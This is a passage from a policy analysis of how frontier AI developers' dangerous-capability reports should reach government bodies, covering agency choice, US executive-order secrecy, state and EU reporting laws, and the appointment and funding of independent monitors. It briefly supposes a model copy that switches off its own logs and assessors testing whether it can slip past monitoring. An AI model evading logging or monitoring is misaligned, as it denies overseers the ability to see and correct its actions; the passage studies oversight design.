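Private holders are not always safer. The VEP's exemption for confidentiality agreements exists partly because sellers of flaws want to sell the same one to several customers. Companies also bury bad news. Uber concealed a 2016 breach affecting 57 million people for about a year. A frontier developer that finds a dangerous capability shortly before a launch has a financial reason to play it down, and no congressional intelligence committee receives an annual count of what it has withheld. These are good reasons to require companies to report, but they don't show that the reports should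 go to an agency with its own hackers.

### Safeguards and the evidence still missing

The most useful protection against state use would be a legal ban on using a capability report, or any flaw found while testing the reported model, for spying or attack. China's experience suggests that the ban would have to bind everyone who later receives the information. A civilian agency could hold the reports and log who opened them, and an inspector with a security clearance could check the log. The government would have to give up some intelligence, and officials would probably want an exception for emergencies. If they got one, a court or a congressional committee should be told each time it is used.

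To keep the government from burying a report, the law could set a deadline for warning whoever can repair the problem. The VEP already gives agencies seven business days to do this once the board has voted to disclose. For reports from developers, the seven days could start when the report arrives, with short extensions that a named senior official would have to justify to Congress. At present, the board can renew a decision to keep a flaw secret every year without limit. Most of the process is policy rather than law, so an administration can change it. Jason Healey, a former government cybersecurity strategist, told Zero Day that he could easily imagine secrecy becoming the default.

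For ordinary software flaws, a simpler protection is for the developer to tell the software's maker on the same day it tells the government. Officials then can't bury the flaw, and it soon loses its value as a weapon because the maker can fix it. This doesn't work for a biological danger or a mathematical break in encryption, where no single maker can supply a fix.

European law protects manufacturers from increased liability for the act of reporting, and a developer that reports in good faith could receive the same protection. Congress could also bar the government from blacklisting a developer on the basis of its report, and require a hearing before any blacklisting. Officials would still need to be able to stop a dangerous release. Even with these rules, they could retaliate by letting a contract lapse, and the motive would be very hard to prove.

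| Fear | What would confirm it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The state uses the capability | A flaw from a developer's report, or from official tests of its model, appears in a government hacking tool | A cleared inspector follows every report for several years and finds no such use |
| The state buries the danger | Officials repeatedly hold reports for months before warning anyone who could act | Published dates show prompt warnings, and the totals include withheld and exempt flaws |
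| The state punishes the developer | Penalties follow reports, and internal messages give the report as a reason | Companies that report serious dangers fare no worse than similar companies that don't |

Evidence about whether the government exploits the flaws it is told about would be the hardest to get, because the records are classified and an agency could have found the same flaw independently. Evidence about punishment would take years to build up, since so few companies make these models. The government could release some of the evidence on secrecy now. Every year it must tell the congressional intelligence committees how many flaws were submitted for review, how many were exempted and how many were disclosed, and it could publish those totals without identifying any of the flaws.

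## How the government body would be chosen and overseen

Rules against exploiting or burying a capability report must apply to a specific agency, and some agencies would find them much harder to follow than others. A ban on using reports for spying, for example, would restrict an intelligence service far more than a standards institute. The US government has divided the work of handling these reports among several agencies by executive order. California and New York have each chosen a state office, and the European Union has chosen a regulator.

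### Six kinds of public body

| Body | Expertise | Secure handling | Power over a developer | Independence and conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agency (NSA) | Hacking and codebreaking | Strongest, with classified networks and vetted staff | Decides which models the June order covers, but can't stop a release | Breaks into foreign systems as part of its job |
| Civilian cyber agency (CISA) | Software flaws and the defence of infrastructure | Long practice with companies' confidential reports | Can give binding orders to civilian federal agencies, but not to developers | Works only on defence; its head answers to the president's cabinet |
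| Technical institute (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST) | Testing AI models | Less experience with the most sensitive secrets | None | Has no use for a hacking tool, but depends on its parent department |
| Economic department (Treasury or Commerce) | Banking or trade; borrows technical staff | Used to market-sensitive information | Commerce can restrict exports | Promotes American business |
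| Regulator (the European AI Office) | AI models and the law on them | Legal duty of confidentiality | Can demand documents and fine companies | Companies may be guarded with a body that can punish them |
| State office (California's Office of Emergency Services) | Disaster planning | Reports exempt from public records requests | Little; the state's attorney general can sue | Free of the White House, but far from national security work |

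The NSA would be the obvious choice to receive a report about hacking if only secrecy and skill mattered, but it also has the most to gain from using what it reads. CISA has no such incentive, but it could do little except warn others if a developer ignored its advice about a release.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) seems a better choice than either. It already tests models before release under voluntary agreements, and the Commerce Department announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Its independence is doubtful, though. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) cites news reports that, days after the president signed the order, the administration asked CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. CAISI may therefore be independent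 of the intelligence agencies but still unable to contradict the White House.

Commerce houses both CAISI and the office that runs export controls, so it could test a model and restrict it quickly. But a developer would be reporting its worst findings to a department that forced two of Anthropic's models off the market in June and is also supposed to help American companies sell abroad. Treasury is a stranger choice because it has no obvious qualification for judging a virus trial. It knows how banks defend themselves, which may explain why it leads the clearinghouse for software flaws.

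The United States has no federal regulator for AI. Fortune (2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is co-sponsoring the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would put oversight of frontier models under civilian leadership. Companies might disclose less to a regulator, as pilots did when the FAA took their reports. But a regulator that can demand documents relies less on voluntary disclosure, and fear of punishment is less of a deterrent to reporting when companies can also be punished for staying silent.

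State offices are the only American candidates outside the president's control. Arnold and Llerena think they will often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to deal with national security. A state emergency office could tell hospitals to disconnect equipment, but would have trouble judging whether a foreign state was likely to steal the model.

No existing body has all the qualities needed, so it is probably best to divide the work. CAISI could receive the report and run the tests, using secure rooms and specialists borrowed from the NSA, while another office decided whether to seek a delay. More people would read the report and decisions would take longer, but no single agency could both use the capability and decide who else was told about it.

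Congress would have to write this into law for it to last. In 2025, Commerce renamed the US AI Safety Institute CAISI and changed its mission. The Treasury's clearinghouse also has a weak legal basis. In a court memorandum, the campaign group Protect Democracy (2026) argues that the clearinghouse, which it calls GOLD EAGLE, depends on statutory protections that were due to expire on 30 September 2026.

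### Where the law sends reports now

Three sets of rules already designate a public body to receive reports. They were written mainly to cover incidents, and they do much less to address a capability that has not yet hurt anyone.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026) | European Union (AI Act and code of practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
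| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office, plus national authorities for some incidents |
| What counts as an incident | "Critical safety incidents", most of which involve actual harm | The same definition | Deaths, serious harm or disruption of infrastructure; the code adds serious security breaches |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
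| Reports before any harm | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | Reports on the risks of internal use | Early notice that a large model exists; a full model report by the time of release |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments of 27 March 2026 brought it closer to California's, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The penalties in the table come from eWeek's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*, which reported them in December, before the amendments. Members of the public, as well as developers,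 will be able to report incidents, according to IRMI. A report needs to include only the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

The new office can also write rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). This power may be the most useful part of the law, because when the first reports arrive with too little detail, officials could ask for more without waiting for another bill.

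California's confidentiality protections are fairly strong. State law exempts incident reports, internal-use assessments and employees' warnings from public records requests. Officials may send reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. Arnold and Llerena criticize some state laws for restricting this kind of sharing. Reporting a finding serves no purpose if the office that receives it can neither act on it nor pass it to someone who can.

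Europe's AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. The code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, generally entitles the AI Office to an unredacted model report.

These rules would miss much of what testing found in the imagined model. Its developer finishes testing on 1 March and plans to release it in June. Nobody has been hurt, so the incident rules don't apply. California might learn something from the next quarterly summary, but that summary covers the dangers of using the model inside the company. The missing logs clearly belong in it. The virus trial might get only a sentence, because most of the people who could misuse that knowledge are outside the company. If the previous summary went out in late February, the next one might not arrive until just before release.

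The summaries have another weakness, which Arnold and Llerena describe in general terms. A company that must report only what its risk assessments find has a reason to assess less carefully if the law sets no minimum standard for those assessments.

Europe's rules come closest to requiring a true capability report. The model report covers the model's dangerous capabilities, including biological ones, and the evidence for them. But it isn't due until the model goes on the market, and the code allows a developer acting in good faith to send an interim version and complete it up to 15 business days later. The AI Office would know months earlier that the model existed, because developers must give notice within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a computing power threshold, but it might not learn what the model could do until June.

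So a developer could obey all three sets of rules and still give nobody a full account of the three dangers between March and June. Legislators could close most of this gap by making the model report, or a short version of it, due a fixed number of days after a serious test result.

### The framework that nobody published

The only American channel designed for this period is the voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409, and its terms are secret. A draft of the order in May would have given the government up to 90 days to review a model, while some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). The signed order set the review period at 30 days.

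On 3 August 2026, a White House official announced that the framework had been finished by the deadline two days earlier. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, staff from the invited companies met officials in Washington to go through the framework. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies there, along with some smaller ones.

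The officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, so even the companies in the room have had to rely largely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that smaller and open-source companies have mostly been left out of the discussions. The document was still unpublished on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

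What the public knows of the contents comes from unnamed people who attended or heard about the meetings. By the account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August:

- A covered model is a closed one, meaning that its developer keeps the weights, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework clearly defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk".
- During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and a detailed log of who uses it.
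- Various administration officials carry out the review, and no single office is in charge.
- Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are as close to public release as possible.

The logs and secure storage are sensible and partly address the concern about leaks. The other terms are poorly suited to early warning. By the time a model is nearly finished, the company has already scheduled its launch, and its staff may have been using earlier versions for months. If several offices share the review, a developer can't be sure who will read its findings, and no official is clearly accountable for a missed danger.

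Leaving out open models is even harder to defend on safety grounds. Nobody can recall published weights, so a warning before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one. The reason may be political, since the administration wants American open models to spread. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), describes the framework as "a pre-release cooperation mechanism", which makes its limits clear.

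A White House official defended the secrecy to Axios, saying the administration wasn't going to broadcast material to everyone "just because things are unclassified". The official added that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than the three that had commented. The order classifies only the benchmark and the threshold. Hiding the benchmark makes sense because a hostile government could learn from it which attacks American officials can detect. That reason doesn't apply to the confidentiality rules, the list of reviewing offices or the steps for submitting a model, which wouldn't help an attacker.

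The secrecy may also reduce the number of reports. Semafor reported that people in the industry worry that companies outside the briefings might not volunteer because they know too little about what they would be volunteering for. On 1 September, Protect Democracy sued four federal offices under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework, the legal authority behind it and the names of the participating companies (*Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026).

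Eight days later, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than two dozen other groups wrote to the president asking him to publish it. The signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for less regulation, to the consumer group Public Citizen. They accepted that officials might have to withhold some passages. Their most practical argument was that Congress is trying to write a law on the same subject without being able to read the existing rules.

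### Licensing in practice

Critics on the left and right have gone further and called the whole arrangement a licensing system. The order explicitly states that it is not one, so they base their argument on what officials did in the weeks after it was issued.

Officials first asked Anthropic to hold back Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its counterpart without the same safeguards, and the company refused. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including those it employed. Anthropic could comply only by switching the models off for all customers, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. It restored access on 30 June, after reaching an agreement with the government.

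OpenAI, by contrast, previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government, and explained that officials had asked for the limited launch. It released the model generally on 9 July, a day after Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light". Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the steps together amounted to licensing, though no single one did. On the right, Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches the same view of the order.

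Tillipman (2026) argues in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* that federal buyers can make the review compulsory for their suppliers by requiring it in contracts. A company that sells nothing to the government could still refuse.

The administration can correctly reply that the framework is voluntary and that Commerce stopped Anthropic's models under export law that long predates the order. Even the Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But a company deciding whether to submit a model will consider what happened to Anthropic as well as the order's wording. The term "licensing" describes OpenAI's position in early July fairly well, though it overstates the government's formal power.

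A real licensing system would at least have published criteria, deadlines and a way to contest a refusal. It would also need a new or existing statute behind it, and Just Security notes that the order invokes none. The present arrangement gives developers much of the burden of a licence without those protections. It also leaves a developer reporting a capability unable to tell whether it is informing a tester or asking for permission, and the developer may write a more guarded report if it suspects the latter.

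### The NSA as both examiner and judge

The secrecy would matter less if someone outside the process could check the results. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (9 October 2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. There is no outside expert to catch a mistake.

The order's wording is a little less clear than this. It has three agencies determine the threshold together, then gives "such a determination" to the NSA's director. That phrase could refer to the threshold, the decision on each model, or both, but on any reading the director makes the final decision.

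Suppose a scoring error in the benchmark gave a model no credit for breaking into a browser. The developer couldn't spot the error, because it can't see the test. The NSA might not look for one, because the result would seem to confirm that its threshold was about right. The NSA also has a conflict of interest in the other direction, because a lower threshold may let it examine more models.

There is a case for leaving both jobs with the NSA because it knows better than anyone which attacks foreign states can already carry out, and so how much a new model would add to their abilities. Liu's first remedy would leave the final decision with cleared agencies, but the Pentagon would designate federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. Liu compares this to FedRAMP, the government's approval scheme for cloud services, in which independent assessors examine a product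 before officials authorise it. The centres Liu names, which include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (the home of CERT/CC), already have secure buildings and technical staff.

These centres don't depend on AI developers for money, which is the independence Liu cares about most, but they do depend on the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) explains that contractors run them, but that each relies on federal support and must keep a long-term relationship with its sponsoring agency. Liu counts the centres' working relationships with the benchmarking agencies as an advantage, but those relationships could also make them slow to tell an important client that its test was wrong. A centre sponsored by another department, such as Energy, would be a better check on the NSA. Because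 the agencies could overrule the assessor, the assessor should be able to send any disagreement to a congressional committee.

Liu's other remedy concerns the trusted partners that receive a model before the public does. No published criteria govern who qualifies. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly giving early access to one political party's national committee before an election but not to the other's. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but if it did, outsiders would have no published rule to cite.

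Liu wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria based on what an organisation does. One criterion might be that the applicant maintains software used in a certain number of hospitals and can release a repair within two weeks. Published criteria would let a group of rural hospitals show that it had been wrongly left out. They would help less if more organisations qualified than could safely be given access, so officials should also publish the list of partners, and their reasons for choosing them, once the model is on general release.

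### Hacking and biology in the same office

Even a well-run version of this system would be designed to deal with cyberattacks. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026), by a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, warns that such a system won't suit biological weapons. Cyberattacks happen every day, so defenders have plenty of examples and established ways to share them, but biological attacks are rare and most of what officials know about the people attempting them is classified. A developer may know that its model helps with a laboratory step without knowing that a particular group is stuck on that step.

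Hersman proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center where developers and intelligence analysts would combine their knowledge. It would start with biological and other weapons of mass destruction. Companies would supply findings about capabilities and suspicious patterns of use, but no identifiable user logs or proprietary information. The centre would take no part in foreign spying or domestic policing, and firewalls would keep its information from being used to punish the companies.

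Some of the obstacles she describes apply to any recipient of a biological report. Export and nonproliferation laws restrict who may receive weapons-related information, so a developer that sends its findings to the wrong person risks penalties, and its lawyers may advise against reporting. Many employees of AI companies can't get security clearances because they are not American citizens. Any law that requires biological reports should therefore name a lawful recipient and protect developers that report to it.

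Her suggestion that companies help govern the centre is less convincing. It would encourage them to share information, but they would be helping to run a body that judges how dangerous their own products are. They could advise on handling procedures without voting on the centre's conclusions.

One body could probably receive both kinds of report if different people assessed them. A developer with a model like the imagined one would report to one place, and somebody would see all three dangers together. The body would pass the virus trial results to biologists with access to intelligence and the hacking results to cyber specialists, much as O'Brien and colleagues proposed. Giving both to the NSA or CISA and hoping that it hires biologists later would be a poor substitute. The two kinds of danger would also need different deadlines.

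### Who would watch the officials

Hickok observes that Executive Order 14409 requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Ordinary oversight still exists, but it was designed for one agency at a time.

Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal departments, can read classified files, so they are well suited to check the access logs and trace what happened to each report. But Treasury, Commerce, Homeland Security and the NSA each have their own, and if a report passed through all four, each inspector general might see only part of how it was handled. Congress could name one to lead. It would also have to consider how secure inspectors general are in their jobs, since President Trump dismissed about seventeen of them in a single night in January 2025.

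Congressional oversight is divided in a similar way. The NSA answers mainly to the intelligence committees, and NIST answers mainly to the science and commerce committees. Several senators have asked the administration about the framework in letters, and the Center for American Progress wants hearings. A standing duty to inform Congress would work better than letters, and the receiving body could meet it by sending one named committee in each chamber a classified account within 30 days of every serious report, including what it did in response and whom it warned.

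Published statistics would let outsiders judge at least the speed of the process. New York's office must publish an annual report, according to Government Technology, and California's emergency office is due to begin publishing annual summaries, without company names, in 2027. The federal body could publish how many models it received, how many it found to be covered, how long each review took, how often it asked for a delay, and how many days passed before it warned the people at risk. Because there are so few frontier developers, monthly figures might reveal whose model was under review, but annual figures would reveal much less.

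Developers also need a way to challenge a decision. The order published in the Federal Register creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. Anthropic disputed the June directive, which it thought rested on a narrow jailbreak, but it got its models back after 18 days by negotiating. The Center for American Progress wants courts to be able to review any restriction, and possibly Congress to be able to override it. Ordinary courts may be too slow for a release planned in weeks. Anthropic waited six months for a ruling against the Pentagon. A small panel of judges with security clearances could hear both sides in private and rule within ten days, while the model is held back.

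If only developers could appeal, though, officials would have to defend their delays but not their decisions to let a release go ahead. A hospital couldn't challenge a decision it didn't know about, but an inspector general could do so on its behalf. The inspector general would review each model that the body had seen and not tried to delay, and check a year later whether anyone had used it to cause the harm described in the developer's report.

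## How an independent monitor would be chosen, paid and checked

A private monitor such as METR works inside a developer by invitation, whereas an inspector general can open an agency's files without the agency's consent. The private monitor sees only what its agreement with the developer allows and can lose that access when the agreement ends, so even an honest monitor has a reason to go easy on the developer. A field experiment in India measured how badly a similar relationship between factories and their pollution auditors distorted the auditors' reports.

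### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat has relied on private auditors, who check a plant's air and water pollution three times a year and send the regulator an annual report. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a customer.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years at 473 plants. As MIT Energy Initiative's *New approach to emissions auditing* describes, they left 240 plants under the old system and changed the rules for the other 233:

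- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid each auditor a fixed fee.
- For a random 20% of audits, an independent agency went back within a few weeks to check the auditor's work.
- In the second year, auditors earned a bonus for accurate reports.

The experiment found that the old system was "largely corrupted", with auditors systematically reporting emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was usually higher. They reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust that damages lungs, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants.

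The researchers chose at random which plants got the new rules, so the rules almost certainly caused both improvements. But the researchers introduced the first three changes together, so nobody can separate the effects of assigning auditors at random, the fixed fee and the repeat visits.

### Copying the experiment with five developers

The common pool would be the easiest feature to copy. Suppose each of five developers hosted ten full-time assessors, and each assessor cost $500,000 a year. The total would be $25 million a year, or $5 million per developer, which is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion a year. If a law set the levy that funds the pool, no developer could reduce it after a bad report.

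Random assignment is harder because there are few monitors and they do different work. A draw could send Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, to judge a virus trial. Assessors also need time to learn a company's systems, and frequent changes would waste much of that time. But the main benefit in Gujarat was presumably that a plant couldn't pick a lenient auditor or drop a strict one. An outside body could achieve this by choosing each developer's monitor for a fixed term of two or three years. The monitor could still choose at random which tests to rerun, which employees to interview and which weeks of records to read, so that the developer couldn't prepare for them.

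A second monitor would do better to repeat a random fifth of the tests in every assessment than to recheck one assessment in five, because there are only a few assessments a year and that would mean rechecking about one a year. Repeating tests works for questions with a definite answer, such as whether a model can break into a particular browser, but less well for judgements like METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. Two honest teams could disagree about that estimate, so a bonus for accuracy should apply only to results that someone can reproduce.

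Gujarat's regulator could also punish plants that broke the pollution limit, so plants had a reason to clean up once auditors reported honestly. A developer has much less reason to change anything if the monitor has no powers and its truthful report stays secret.

### Five ways to appoint a monitor

| Who chooses | Example | Who pays | Who can dismiss the monitor | Who sees the unredacted report |
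|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The embedded assessors of autumn 2026 | The developer, or the monitor's donors | The developer, by ending or not renewing the agreement | The developer, and anyone else the contract names |
| The developer, from a list of government licence holders | The verifiers in the FRONTIER Act | Normally the developer | The developer can switch to another licence holder; the government can withdraw a licence | The verifier and the developer, plus the government if the law requires it |
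| A random draw | Gujarat's reformed audits | A common pool | Whoever runs the pool | The regulator |
| An industry body | The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | Member companies | The members acting together | The body and the company it inspected |
| A public body, under statute | Bank examiners | A levy or taxes | The public body, under rules set by law | The public body and the company |

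American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. It inspects its members' plants and keeps its ratings confidential. The companies had a strong reason to police one another, because another accident anywhere could have ended the industry. AI developers share some of that interest, but they are also competing with each other, and a confidential rating from an association of developers would do little to reassure a hospital.

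A licence keeps out incompetent monitors, but a developer can still choose the most agreeable licence holder. With five large customers in the market, a monitor that served all of them equally would lose a fifth of its income if one left, and a monitor with a single customer would lose all of it.

Company accounting offers a partial remedy. American companies still pay their own auditors, but since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 a committee of independent directors, rather than the managers, has had to hire them. The auditor's lead partner must hand over after five years. A company that dismisses its auditor has four business days to tell investors, and must disclose any recent disagreements with the auditor. Legislators could apply the disclosure rule to AI monitors at almost no cost. A developer could still remove a critical monitor, but it would have to disclose the dismissal and any recent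 disagreements.

The strongest arrangement would combine several of these methods. A public body would license monitors, collect a levy and assign the monitors for fixed terms, while they kept the right to publish. An administration could fill the public body with its own allies or the developers', but multi-year funding and fixed terms for the body's leaders would make that harder.

### Licensed verifiers

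The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July with Representative Trahan's support, would have a federal under secretary license and oversee "independent verification organisations", according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Each "very large" developer would have to retain one to continuously assess its safety policy, governance, risk monitoring and safeguards. The verifier would see unredacted material.

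*Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the bill, puts the thresholds for a very large developer at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending on AI development, which about five companies would meet. Developers in the next tier, with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending over three years, would need only an annual independent audit.

An earlier draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), distinguished two jobs for a licensed verifier, auditing whether the developer had obeyed the law and assessing whether its safeguards were adequate. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* considers a narrower review of whether a company is following its own policy. Such a review is useful, but a company with a weak policy could still pass it. Anthropic's main safety policy has no threshold for hacking, for example, so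 a reviewer who checked only compliance could pass a model that broke into every browser.

*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the *Washington Examiner*, supports having CAISI decide how much risk is acceptable, working with the White House science office, national security agencies and outside experts. The verifier would then test models against a pass mark that neither it nor the developer had chosen. This seems right, because a verifier that set its own pass mark could lower it to attract customers.

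The word "retain" is a worry because it ordinarily means that the company selects and pays the verifier, as the plants did under Gujarat's old system. The licensing official could catch some bad work, but would have to look for it. If Congress keeps the licences, it could remove much of the problem by letting the under secretary assign the verifiers and pay them from a levy.

Others doubt that a private market is ready. In its August blueprint for a federal law, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) would begin with government examiners and add accredited private verifiers only when "a robust market that can resist capture exists". In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's proposed federal framework, Khan (2026) argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, the government could run assessments faster and more independently than private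 assessors.

Khan's argument about independence is stronger than the one about speed. Five companies are too few to support many competing verifiers, while a government can pay its examiners regardless of what they find. But METR had people inside Anthropic within weeks of the chief executive's promise, and federal hiring rarely moves that fast. Voluntary agreements could provide monitoring while a government team forms. ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, asked Senate leaders in September to make auditing mandatory and independent because, they wrote, the companies' voluntary commitments go only as far as the companies allow.

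### Grading the audit

An auditor could call a model low-risk after two weeks of testing its public version or after a year inside the company. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show readers how thorough an audit was. The lowest level is an audit of a particular system over a limited period. The highest is continuous checking that would remain reliable even if the company were trying to deceive the auditors. All four levels depend on auditors having access to non-public information.

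A published level would help a hospital or a legislator who can't judge the audit's methods. It would also expose a developer that advertised a clean audit after giving the auditors very little to examine. However, the paper's many authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so these monitors helped write the scale that would be used to grade them. They know the work better than almost anyone, but before adopting the scale, a public body should have it reviewed by people with no stake in auditing.

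Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) would build each assessment around the developer's own safety claims, which the assessors would try to verify or disprove. For the imagined model, the developer might claim that its monitoring would catch any copy that switched off its logs, and the assessors could try to get such a copy past the monitoring. This gives the assessors a clear question and makes it harder to give a vague verdict. It also lets the developer influence what is assessed, since a company that makes no claim about biology gives the assessors nothing to test there. An outside body should therefore set a minimum list of claims.

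GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear routes for raising urgent findings. Those routes matter most before release, when a quarterly report could come too late.

Better standards won't solve a shortage of good tests. Krywko (2026) points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A monitor may follow every step of a standard and still miss a capability that nobody has thought to test for. An assurance level therefore describes how carefully the auditors looked rather than how safe the model is.

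### Federal examiners inside the companies

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) would place federal employees inside AI developers. The document names no author, so it is hard to know whose interests or which party it represents.

NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would first write a common scale of hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards for each level. They would publish it within six months. A dedicated team of examiners would then work at the companies building the most advanced models, with full access to facilities and models, and review the safeguards while each model was still in development. The examiners would deal only with national security, not content moderation or business decisions. For military AI, defence contractors would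 have to disclose known risks and serious incidents to the government, and companies that knowingly concealed serious risks could face civil liability and penalties.

The examiners the document calls "independent" would be independent only of the company, so a developer that told them about a capability would in practice be telling the government. The proposal doesn't explain whether examiners could stop a release, which agency would employ them, or whether they could publish what they found.

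The proposal models its examiners on federal oversight of major financial institutions and nuclear power plants. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, keeps examiners at the largest ones all year. By law, they can examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The bank pays for this supervision through fees that the agency sets, but it can't choose its examiners or send them away. When examiners find a weakness, they tell the bank's managers and board to correct it. If the bank doesn't, the agency can issue a binding order, impose fines or remove executives. Deliberately obstructing an examination is a crime.

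METR can't force Anthropic to hand over a document or make an engineer answer questions. If Anthropic refuses a request for a document, METR can publish that fact, and if Anthropic ignores a finding, METR can only criticise the company in public. A contract couldn't give METR the power to punish a false answer as a crime, because that takes legislation.

But regulators don't always use their legal powers. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The supervisors had seen many of the problems but were too slow to force the bank to fix them. Depositors didn't know about the warnings because bank examination findings are confidential. Federal AI examiners would probably work under similar secrecy, so they shouldn't replace monitors who can publish.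 An examiner could order a developer to wait, and a monitor could tell the public if the examiner had missed or ignored a danger.

### Money, careers and access

More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September. Signatories included people from METR, Transluce and SecureBio, all in a personal capacity, so the letter is a fair guide to what monitors themselves consider acceptable. It asks that:

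- frontier developers neither own nor govern the monitor, and have no other significant business with it;
- no payment or reward depend on what the monitor finds;
- the monitor disclose and reduce conflicts of interest, and keep full editorial control;
- each developer admit several monitors and let them explain where they disagree with each other or with its staff;
- any redaction process be limited in time, and protect only important interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.

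The payment rule still leaves monitors with a reason to please the companies that hire them. Even if Gujarat's plants had paid the same fee for good and bad reports, their auditors would have known that a good report was more likely to get them hired again. The letter partly addresses this by also calling for funding that monitors can count on after an unflattering report, but it doesn't explain where the money should come from. A levy would meet this condition, as would donors with no stake in AI companies, although donors may also prefer certain conclusions. The federally funded research centres that the Federation of American Scientists proposes as assessors take no money from developers but depend on government agencies.

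METR said in 2025 that AI companies did not pay it for evaluations, though some had given it free access to models and computing credits. Those credits are worth money, and METR would find its work difficult without them. Apollo Research may also have a commercial interest, since its website promotes its product Watcher. If a developer became a major Watcher customer, Apollo would have a business tie of the kind the letter rules out. Publishing a list of large customers would let outsiders check for such ties.

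People also move between developers and monitors. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, both used to work at OpenAI. Brundage now runs an institute that promotes independent audits. Such experience is valuable because former employees know which records exist and which questions a manager would rather avoid. They may be harsher critics than strangers, but they may also have friends at the company or still own shares in it.

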